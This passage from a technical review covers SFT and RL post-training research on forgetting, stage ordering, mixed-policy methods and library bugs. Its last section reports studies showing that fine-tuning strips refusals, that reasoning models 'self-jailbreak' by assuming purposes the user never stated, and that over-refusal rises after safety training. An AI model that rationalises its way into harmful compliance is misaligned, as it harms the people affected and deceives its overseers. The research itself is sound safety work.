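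Chen and colleagues examined this intuition with simulations on a number line. The target had three quarters of its probability in an "old" bell curve around −3 and one quarter in a "new" one around 3.5. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the policy's overlap with each curve changed, and stopped when the overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9.

In the first simulation, the policy was a single bell curve that started near the old one and could reach the new one only by moving or stretching. The intuition held in this case, since forward KL lost 0.64 of the old overlap and reverse KL lost 0.70.

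In the second case, the policy had two bell curves. One covered the old behaviour and held three quarters of the probability, and the other started at 0.5, some distance from its target. Training with forward KL on samples from the new target curve stretched the policy's second curve and moved probability away from the first, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost unchanged, because samples from the first already matched the target. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the policy with two curves, because it can already do many things.

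The comparison is not quite even, because the forward-KL run that learned the new curve used 15 times the learning rate of the reverse-KL run. At the lower rate, forward KL kept the old curve but failed to learn the new one. Reverse KL also began to forget when the team moved the policy's second curve further from its target, so its protection against forgetting depends on the new behaviour being fairly close to something the model already does. Several studies in 2026 also found forgetting after RL in real models.

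In March 2026, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved theorems that formalise this account and showed that the direction of KL is only part of the explanation. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the policy gives to the old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours do not overlap and the policy already represents both correctly, the SFT loss on new data alone is $-\ln(1-w)$ plus a constant. This term is 1.39 when $w$ is 0.75 and falls to zero only when $w$ is zero, so training on new examples for long enough removes the old behaviour completely. Reverse KL to a target with an old share of $\alpha$ has its minimum at $w = \alpha$, and the gradient that could distort the old behaviour shrinks roughly as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two behaviours in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a distance of 2 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

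But the two objectives have different targets, because the reverse KL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. When the theorists mixed a fraction $\lambda$ of old examples into the SFT data, the optimum moved to $w = \lambda$, so SFT retained exactly as much old behaviour as its data contained. The same remedy had worked for McCloskey and Cohen and for InstructGPT. Old examples can also help RL, for a different reason. If the old behaviour makes up only 1 per cent of samples, about 53 per cent of batches of 64 contain no example of it, and an update on such a batch can't protect it. Drawing 5 per cent of samples from old data reduces this to about 2 per cent of batches, and reweighting the samples keeps the objective the same.

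The theory differs from practice in two ways. Its target includes the old behaviour because of the KL penalty, but Shenfeld's and Chen's experiments showed little forgetting without one. The theory also leaves out prompts. When a language model trains on mathematics, its old abilities mostly concern other prompts, for which neither RL nor SFT draws samples. The theorems therefore explain how training can preserve different ways of answering the same prompt, but not why a model trained on number puzzles can still hold a conversation, which depends on how different prompts share the model's weights.

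### Fresh data and old data

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forward KL predicts forgetting, using their two smallest models. Across all methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. For each model and task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop, as *RL's Razor* predicts. Between tasks, however, a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Training the small Qwen model on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL of 34.9 nats and lowered its scores on other tasks by 0.9 points, while training it on general knowledge with a form of SFT produced a KL of only 3.0 nats and lowered them by 14.0 points. Since KL adds up over tokens, longer responses may partly explain this. KL may still be useful for comparing methods on one task, but no single value is safe for every task.

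That form of SFT, which they call Self-SFT, is harder for *RL's Razor* to explain. Its data consists of correct answers sampled from the model before training. According to Shenfeld's theory, this is the oracle data that requires the least drift, and SFT on it beat RL in the toy task. In Chen's experiments, however, Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. After Self-SFT on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and only 0.3 after GRPO.

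The measured KL suggests an explanation. The model moved 39.3 nats with Self-SFT and 4.1 with GRPO, so Self-SFT took it far from the policy that had generated its training data. In the toy task, an answer is one of ten digits, and a modest number of labels is enough to estimate the whole distribution well. In Chen's experiment, an answer was a paragraph of reasoning, and the model saw at most five sampled answers per question, each of them twice. It could lower its loss by learning those particular texts instead of the distribution they were sampled from. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

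Training on fresh samples avoided most of this problem. In Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, and ordinary SFT trains it on the correct ones. On instructions and general knowledge, both Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT, Iterative-SFT and 1–0 REINFORCE all train on the model's own correct answers, and differ mainly in whether the model writes them once, once per pass or at every step. SFT and RL therefore have no sharp boundary in this respect, and a developer can get much of the protection against forgetting without generating new answers for every update.

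SFT on data from RL also helps another model retain what it knows. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning enables MLLMs learning Novel Tasks Stably* (2025), published a month before Lai's paper, reported that SFT on correct answers collected during an RL run taught a model the new task quickly and preserved its prior knowledge. Chen and colleagues repeated this with text-only models and found slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than with RL. In Shenfeld's toy task, SFT on labels from a network trained with RL matched that network on both the new and old tasks.

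These experiments suggest that low forgetting comes mostly from the data. RL helps by continuing to supply suitable data as the model changes, and by using wrong answers and baselines to learn more from it. If so, SFT on another model's answers should do little harm when that model writes much like the student. Being from the same model family is not enough to ensure this. Chen's SFT answers came from a Llama model, yet the Llama students forgot more than the Qwen students on all three tasks at the larger size. To know whether a teacher is close enough, a developer has to measure how likely the teacher's answers are under the student.

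## Reversing, repeating and mixing the two stages, 2025–2026

If SFT on another model's answers damages a model's existing abilities, it may also damage what the model has just learned from RL. The usual order avoids this by putting RL last. In 2025 researchers began to test the reverse order and methods that merge the two stages.

### Supervised training after reinforcement learning

Fu, Chen and colleagues compared the two orders in *SRFT* (June 2025). They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with a lot of mathematics in its pretraining, and used about 46,000 problems with correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. SFT trained the model to imitate the solutions, while RL used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the average of five mathematics benchmarks.

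| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 64.8 | 34.0 |
| SFT | 21.2 | 83.0 | 47.3 |
| RL | 21.2 | 83.6 | 49.4 |
| RL, then SFT | 10.5 | 73.6 | 37.4 |
| RL, then SFT with a KL penalty | 13.1 | 70.2 | 38.3 |
| SFT, then RL | 24.5 | 86.4 | 52.5 |

SFT after RL lowered the average by 12 points. If SFT had only erased what the model learned from RL, the model should have ended near 47.3, the score that SFT reached from the base model. It ended ten points lower, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop.

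Fu and colleagues link the result to entropy. After RL, the policy was almost deterministic. When SFT began, its entropy rose rapidly and its accuracy dropped. The entropy then fell slowly and levelled off after about 90 steps. In the base model, SFT caused only a brief rise in entropy, followed by a steady fall as accuracy improved. They conclude that RL reduces a model's plasticity, its capacity to learn from later training. This is plausible, but they observed entropy without varying it. A direct test would apply the same SFT to RL models with different entropies, which could be produced by using DAPO's looser clipping in some of the RL runs.

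The row with a KL penalty is weak evidence on whether such a penalty can protect what a model learned through RL. The penalty measured distance from the base model, not from the model after RL, so it penalised RL's changes as well as SFT's. The row also nearly matches the paper's result for SFT with the same penalty on the base model, without any RL. That result has identical scores on four of the five benchmarks and an average of 38.2, so the two rows may well describe the same run.

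In October 2025, Yuan, Chen and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*. They found that SFT changed the weights far more than RL did in every layer, and suggested that these larger changes overwrite the smaller ones from RL. When they randomly undid half of the weight changes after training, the RL model's average score fell from 35.5 to 29.9, while the SFT model's fell only from 29.3 to 28.4. SFT therefore makes many changes that the model can do without, while nearly all of RL's are necessary.

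The overwriting remains a hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues cite Fu's experiment to explain the harm that SFT does after RL, but that experiment undid weight changes at random, which is not the same as replacing them with others. Shenfeld's toy experiments also cast some doubt on the hypothesis, because the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did.

Their remedy, MIFO, alternates between RL and short periods of SFT. It applies SFT only to problems the model rarely solves, and only to the tokens the model is most uncertain about. It also freezes the weights that RL changed most until SFT ends, which is like EWC with an infinite penalty for changing a few weights and no penalty for changing the rest. The team reports better reasoning scores than earlier combined methods, using 1.5 per cent of the SFT data and 20.4 per cent of the RL data that the previous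 best method used.

### A proof that each stage harms the other's objective

In January 2026, four researchers at Huawei argued that the conflict is unavoidable in either order. Their paper, *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), proves one theorem for each order.

The theorem for SFT followed by RL makes three main assumptions. Both stages draw their prompts from the same distribution, the SFT model reproduces the distribution of answers in its dataset exactly, and RL then reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the SFT model as the reference. Substituting the formula for that optimum into the SFT loss shows that RL raises the loss by

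$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\,r(x,y)\,]\Big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the SFT model's answers. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average exponential is at least as large as the average exponent, so $C$ can't be negative. It is zero only if all the answers in the data to a given prompt earn the same reward.

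This result is less surprising than it sounds. $C$ is the forward KL divergence from the SFT model to the RL model. A model that matches its dataset exactly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its answers, whether from RL or random noise, raises the loss. The rise need not be bad. Suppose half the answers in a dataset are right and half are wrong, and SFT has copied these proportions. With a reward of 1 for right answers and $\beta = 0.1$, RL raises the share of right answers from 50 to 99.995 per cent. The SFT loss rises by 4.3 nats because the model now almost never gives the dataset's wrong answers.

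The theorem for RL followed by SFT depends on a stronger assumption. With $J$ for the expected reward, it requires every policy $\pi$ within a certain distance of the RL policy to satisfy

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{RL}})$$

for some positive $\lambda$. If SFT moves the policy by at least $a$ nats, the reward then falls by at least $a\lambda$. The assumption is nearly the conclusion, since it already states that every move away from the RL policy costs reward.

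The assumption often fails, too. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy after RL was right only 45 per cent of the time, so SFT on correct answers could still raise the reward. If a problem has two correct answers, SFT can also shift probability from one to the other without reducing the reward. A weaker proposition in the same paper holds without this assumption, but it only limits how much a small amount of SFT can improve the reward, so some improvement is still possible.

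Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether English sentences from a dataset of 10,657 were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose at once and ended higher than in the original model. When SFT followed RL, the reward fell sharply and accuracy ended at about 67 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent before any training. The team accepted the right label anywhere in the output to avoid penalising a change of format alone.

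The first result is only a rise in loss, and the team did not report whether the model's judgements became worse. The second is a loss of accuracy, but on one easy task with a very small model. Neither the theorems nor the test compares the final models from the two orders on the same measure of quality. A later stage can worsen an earlier stage's objective and still produce a better model, as happened when Fu and colleagues ran RL after SFT.

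### Supervised training as preparation for RL

If RL comes last, the SFT stage matters mainly as a starting point for RL. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (August 2025), Jin, Lv and colleagues tracked the damage from SFT and its repair by RL. They used a text version of Chu's card game, with the same rule change between training and test. The table gives the percentage of games solved under the changed rules.

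| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

Performance under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then declined, while performance under the training rules kept improving. RL with PPO reversed about three quarters of Llama's decline and almost all of Qwen's much smaller decline. After too much SFT, however, RL could no longer restore performance, as Chu and colleagues had also found. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores abilities and does not create new ones. One card game is narrow evidence for that conclusion, particularly since neither RL model scored higher than its own best SFT checkpoint. A developer could have kept most of the ability without any RL by stopping SFT early.

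They also looked for the damage in the weights. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pairs of directions and a strength for each pair. SFT and RL barely changed the strengths but rotated the directions. Restoring the original directions for the strongest 20 per cent of pairs, or only in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80 per cent of the performance under the changed rules and took far less compute than an RL run.

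Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that developers can pick the wrong SFT checkpoint for RL when they choose it by benchmark scores, as they usually do. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours, and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43 per cent of the variation in the score after RL.

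Some ways of raising the score after SFT led to a lower score after RL. Training on the same data for eight passes instead of two had this effect. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score fastest, because these solutions resembled what the model already wrote, but the final score was much lower than with solutions of mixed lengths. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, more passes of SFT greatly improved the score before RL but reduced the score after it.

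Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model overfits. The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem 4 times in 256 attempts, its pass@1 is 1.6 per cent but its pass@64 is about 69 per cent. Such a problem is useful in RL because GRPO can learn from the occasional success. The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement after SFT and the score after RL, where 1 means that the measurement puts the models in exactly the right order.

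| What varied in SFT | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and passes, Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and passes, Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples, Llama 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples, Mistral 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entry for held-out loss because models trained on different kinds of examples have no common validation set. Even pass@1 was a fairly good guide in these experiments, so Kang and colleagues' results show that SFT scores are sometimes misleading but still useful.

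Instead of choosing among finished SFT models, one can change the SFT loss to suit the RL that follows. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, published such a method, PEAR, in February. The idea is that a teacher's solution may begin with a step that the student can take and continue in a way that the student never would. Once RL begins, the student takes the step and gets lost. PEAR therefore multiplies the loss on token $t$ by

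$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j>t}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where $T$ is the length of the solution and $\gamma = 0.999$ slightly discounts distant tokens. The weight depends on everything after the token and not on the token itself. If each of the next 50 tokens has a log-probability 0.05 lower under the student than under the teacher, the weight is about $e^{-2.5}$, or 0.08. The team clips both the ratios and the final weights, because a product over thousands of tokens would otherwise be extremely large or small.

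All four models in the main comparison had higher average mathematics scores after identical RL when they were first trained with PEAR instead of ordinary SFT. Three gained 4 to 6 points. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's solutions, scored 14 per cent with ordinary SFT and 39 per cent with PEAR. Much of this gain is probably because PEAR damaged the model less than ordinary SFT did. After RL, the model solved 1 per cent of AIME 2024 problems with ordinary SFT and 14 per cent with PEAR, but DeepSeek had reported 28.9 per cent for it before any further training. Different limits on answer length may explain some of the gap from DeepSeek's figure.

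Weighting each token only by its own ratio worked much worse. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average after RL was 30 per cent with that method, 36 with ordinary SFT and 41 with PEAR. RL also changed the weights less after PEAR than after the other kinds of SFT. These findings agree with the experiments on forgetting, since PEAR favours the parts of the teacher's solutions that the student might have written. Zhang and colleagues also found that, across the SFT losses they compared, a higher pass@k after SFT did not always lead to a better model after RL, which qualifies the result on pass@k.

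### Mixed-policy training

In mixed-policy training, each update uses both the model's own answers (on-policy data) and a teacher's solutions (off-policy data). The main motivation is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its answers are wrong, and a teacher's solution can give it a correct answer to learn from.

LUFFY, which Jianhao Yan and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds teacher solutions to GRPO's groups. Suppose the model writes seven wrong answers and the teacher's solution is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantage is 2.65 for the teacher's solution and −0.38 for each wrong answer.

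Correct importance weighting would divide the student's probability for each token by the teacher's. LUFFY sets the teacher's probability to 1, so the ratio is just the student's probability $\pi$. A token with $\pi = 0.01$ then gets a hundredth of the usual gradient, although the student often has the most to learn from such tokens. LUFFY therefore replaces $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+\lambda)$, which changes the weight on the gradient from $\pi$ to $\lambda\pi/(\pi+\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 have almost equal weights, 0.083 and 0.090.

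SRFT, the method named in the title of Fu's paper, also uses teacher solutions in GRPO's groups, but adds ordinary SFT on the same solutions. The SFT term has a weight of $0.5\,e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the policy's current entropy, so imitation weakens when the policy is uncertain. The model's own correct answers have a weight of $0.1\,e^{H}$, which slows the loss of variety when entropy is already low. In Fu's main comparison, SRFT averaged about 59 per cent on the five mathematics benchmarks, LUFFY 55.5, and SFT followed by RL 54.5. Better results than the usual order were also reported for several other mixed methods.

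### Two bugs in the baselines

In April 2026, Limozin, Durech and colleagues traced much of this apparent progress to two bugs in widely used training programs, which had made SFT look worse than it is (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*).

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. When the optimiser's data was kept in main memory to save space on the GPU, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradient of the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the data had no effect. The bug entered the library in September 2024 and produced no error message.

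The other bug was in how OpenRLHF and some other programs averaged the loss. They computed an average for each small batch and then averaged those averages. If one small batch contains 100 response tokens and another 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately to measure their effects on SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average score on six benchmarks was 48.3 per cent with both bugs, 49.1 with only the averaging fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separate program that does not use DeepSpeed gave 53.8. The mixed methods ran on that program, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the SFT models they were compared with.

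The team then repeated the usual order with correct SFT and 500 steps of GRPO. The table compares the scores from this run with those of three mixed methods. HPT switches a problem from GRPO to SFT when all the model's answers to it are wrong. The column for other subjects covers science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other subjects | Llama 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
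| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

On mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best published mixed method by 3.8 points on the Qwen model and by 22.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B. A version with only 50 RL steps, at a higher learning rate, still scored 55.6 on the Qwen model and needed about half as much computation as LUFFY.

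The gap is probably large on Llama because the model started out weaker in mathematics. After SFT, it earned about 60 per cent of the available reward when RL began. With the mixed methods it started near zero, and LUFFY's reward hardly rose in 500 steps. A few teacher solutions in each batch were not enough to teach a general-purpose model mathematics during RL.

After this comparison, the main evidence that mixing beats the usual order no longer holds, though the comparison has limits. Most of the scores for mixed methods come from their own papers, some of which used a simpler prompt on Llama. SRFT still has the best score on other subjects. All the mixed methods started from a base model, and nobody has reported what they add after proper SFT.

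SRFT's developers did not use DeepSpeed for SFT, but their learning rate was a problem, at only a tenth of the one used in the LUFFY project. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced these SFT settings, the model scored 48.3 per cent on six benchmarks, against 53.8 with the higher learning rate and a smaller batch. The higher score reduces SRFT's advantage over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Correcting the weak settings strengthens half of Fu's claim about order, that RL works well after SFT. On the five benchmarks in Fu's table, the corrected models average 57.1 per cent after SFT and 62.5 per cent after SFT and RL. The other half, about SFT after RL, is now uncertain, because Fu's paper lists only one SFT configuration, and the model trained in that order presumably had the same low learning rate. With a higher rate, that model might have learned more from SFT, or lost more of what it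 had learned from RL. Limozin's team did not train a model in the reverse order, so nobody has measured the gap between the two orders with good SFT settings.

Answer length may have added to the gap. SFT on R1's solutions makes a model wordy. In Limozin's experiment, answers averaged about 5,000 tokens after SFT, and RL then shortened them to about 3,700. Both teams cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, which penalises models that finish with SFT more than those that finish with RL.

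### Supervised stages in released models

Some developers run SFT on models that have already gone through RL. Alibaba did this with Qwen3, whereas DeepSeek-R1's second SFT stage started again from the base model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages: SFT on long reasoning, RL on mathematics and code, a second round of SFT that taught the model to answer either with or without a long chain of reasoning, and a final round of RL on general requests. The table gives the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model when it reasons before answering.

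| Benchmark | After first RL | After second SFT | After final RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

SFT after RL lowered the model's scores by about two points in mathematics and one in programming, far less than the 12-point drop in Fu's experiment. The source of the data is a likely reason. The Qwen team had the model from the RL stage write the reasoning examples for the second SFT stage and kept the correct ones, so that SFT would not undo the gains from RL. The team did not test a teacher's solutions for comparison, so this explanation remains an inference. The final RL stage lowered both scores a little further. The team accepted these losses in exchange for a more versatile model.

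In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used SFT after RL to get past a plateau. Limite is a one-billion-parameter mathematics model trained first on 5.5 million solutions by a larger model, then with a short run of DPO and two runs of RL. The second RL run brought almost no improvement and eventually collapsed. The team took a checkpoint from before the collapse, identified the areas of mathematics where it was weak, and gave it two short rounds of SFT on problems from those areas. Larger Qwen models wrote many of the solutions, but the data also included the current model's own solutions to limit drift.

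After each round, the team averaged the model's weights from before and after SFT. An equal average keeps half of every weight change. Yuan's experiment suggests why this might work, because an SFT model lost less than a point when the researchers undid a random half of its changes. A third RL run then started from the averaged model.

| Benchmark | First RL | Second RL | SFT and averaging | Third RL |
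|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 91.4 | 94.0 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| BeyondAIME | 65.3 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| Apex Shortlist | 33.4 | 32.1 | 43.4 | 50.8 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 25.1 |

SFT and averaging raised four of the five scores by 4 to 11 points. Some of the gain came from a longer answer limit, which the team raised from about 61,000 to 127,000 tokens for the last two columns. With the longer limit, the model from the second RL run averaged 18,000 to 32,000 tokens per answer on these benchmarks, so the old limit probably cut off only a minority of its answers. Prignano and colleagues found that averaging balanced the new abilities from SFT against the habits learned in RL, but they did not publish scores for the SFT checkpoints before averaging. Limite's results therefore show that SFT can help a model after RL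 has stalled, but not how much of the protection came from averaging and how much from including the model's own solutions.

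## Whether safety training survives later training, 2023–2026

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually towards the end of post-training. Many of these models then go through further training to adapt them to a customer's task or improve their reasoning. The new data rarely contains harmful requests, so nothing in the loss or the reward preserves the refusals. They are as vulnerable to this further training as mathematical skills learned through RL are to later SFT on another model's answers.

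### Harmless fine-tuning and the first few tokens

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then tested them with 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama and from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Deliberate attacks did far more harm, with fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raising GPT-3.5's rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent.

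Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data may do damage because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. They also tried mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data, a remedy similar to one that had worked for InstructGPT's benchmark scores. Adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca gave GPT-3.5 a harmfulness rate of 19.7 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent without them. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the rate stayed well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

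According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", it tends to complete the refusal, but if it starts to answer, little stops it from continuing. Later training can therefore remove most refusals with very little average drift per token. The proposed remedy is a fine-tuning loss that restricts change in the early tokens and leaves later ones freer to adapt.

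The alternative is to make the safety training itself affect later tokens in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO, averaged over three models. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the opening words of an answer.

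### Reasoning training without safety data

Reasoning training can weaken a model's safety training more than fine-tuning on Alpaca did. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested openly available reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the requests before they were trained on mathematics, code or science, and with 60 to 95 per cent afterwards. The reasoning training for one model used only 1,000 examples.

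The affected models included some trained by SFT, some by RL and one by both. UniReason is the main evidence that RL alone can remove refusals, which seems to contradict the finding that RL preserves old abilities. The other RL example, NVIDIA's Nemotron, is weaker evidence because its refusals may have been gone before RL started. It came from the ProRL project, which began with a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's examples.

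The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95 to 99 per cent as unsafe. Between 20 and 60 per cent of the harmful answers followed reasoning that justified complying, for instance by assuming a legitimate purpose the user had never mentioned. In most of these cases, the reasoning had first identified the request as harmful or illegal. Measurements of one model's internal activity also showed a much stronger tendency to comply than in the model it came from.

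This is more a change in behaviour than a loss of knowledge, and 50 examples of safe reasoning in the training data were enough to reverse it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with them refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance. Protecting the first few tokens would probably help less here, because a reasoning model refuses or complies only after it has written its reasoning.

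### The cost of adding safety later

Safety training after reasoning training can lower reasoning scores, a loss known as the safety tax. Its size depends heavily on the data and the method. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared three SFT datasets with RL on two reasoning models. RL used the same prompts as STAR-1, one of the datasets, and a reward model scored the responses. The table gives the percentage of risky requests each model refused on the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

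| Training | R1-distilled 7B, refusals | AIME | GPQA | Qwen3-8B, refusals | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41 | 39.6 | 46.5 | 43 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 29 | 67.6 | 57.0 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| RL | 66 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Of the methods compared, RL made both models safest, with almost no loss of reasoning ability. But results for the three SFT datasets differ from one another more than the best of them differs from RL. SFT on STAR-1 barely lowered AIME scores, while SafeChain made both models worse at reasoning without making either safer. The RL runs had a KL penalty and the SFT runs did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

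Safety training with RL can also lower general performance. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained R1-distilled models with a reward that judged only whether a response was safe. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on five general benchmarks fell from 65.5 to 61.8 with GRPO and 62.1 with PPO, about as much as with SFT on STAR-1 (61.5). At 14 billion parameters, the average fell by about one point with RL and nearly five with SFT. Jia's reward model may have helped protect reasoning because it was trained on general preferences and could also reward good answers.

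Sun and colleagues' own method trains on safety and reasoning problems together and removes the conflict between them from each update. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces the safety gradient with

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

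If $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.5, 1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0, 1)$, which keeps only the part of the safety step that doesn't affect reasoning. This guarantees that reasoning won't get worse only for very small steps and on the kind of reasoning problems in the batch.

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8 on the general benchmarks, close to its original 65.5, though its score on one programming benchmark fell by six points. Without the projection, it scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500, and its safety scores were similar or lower. After safety training, the model also refused 48 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones on three test sets, up from about 5 per cent. Adding harmless examples to the RL data reduced this to 22 per cent but lowered safety by about three points.

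### Safety data from the model itself

The experiments on forgetting suggest another solution, which is to let the model write its own safety data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *THINKSAFE*. A reasoning model that usually complies with harmful requests produces few refusals to learn from, so they add an instruction to the prompt telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. They filter the responses with a safety classifier, then use SFT to train the model to give the remaining responses without the instruction, and to give its own normal answers to harmless requests.

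Their theoretical argument resembles the one in *RL's Razor*. If a filter accepts a share $\alpha$ of the original model's responses, then any distribution $q$ of accepted responses satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\ln\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the original model restricted to accepted responses. The first term is unavoidable. It is 3 nats if the model refuses a harmful request 5 per cent of the time, and 0.01 if the filter accepts 99 per cent of its answers to a harmless one. The second term is zero only if the safety data has the same distribution as the model's own accepted responses. A teacher's data usually doesn't, and the added instruction also shifts the distribution somewhat.

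The team compared the method with online training on the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The failure rate in the table is the average of the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the rate of refusing harmless requests on a fourth. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has been instructed to refuse.

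| Training | Failure rate | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| SFT on R1's answers (SafeChain) | 45.3 | 39.9 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with forward KL | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
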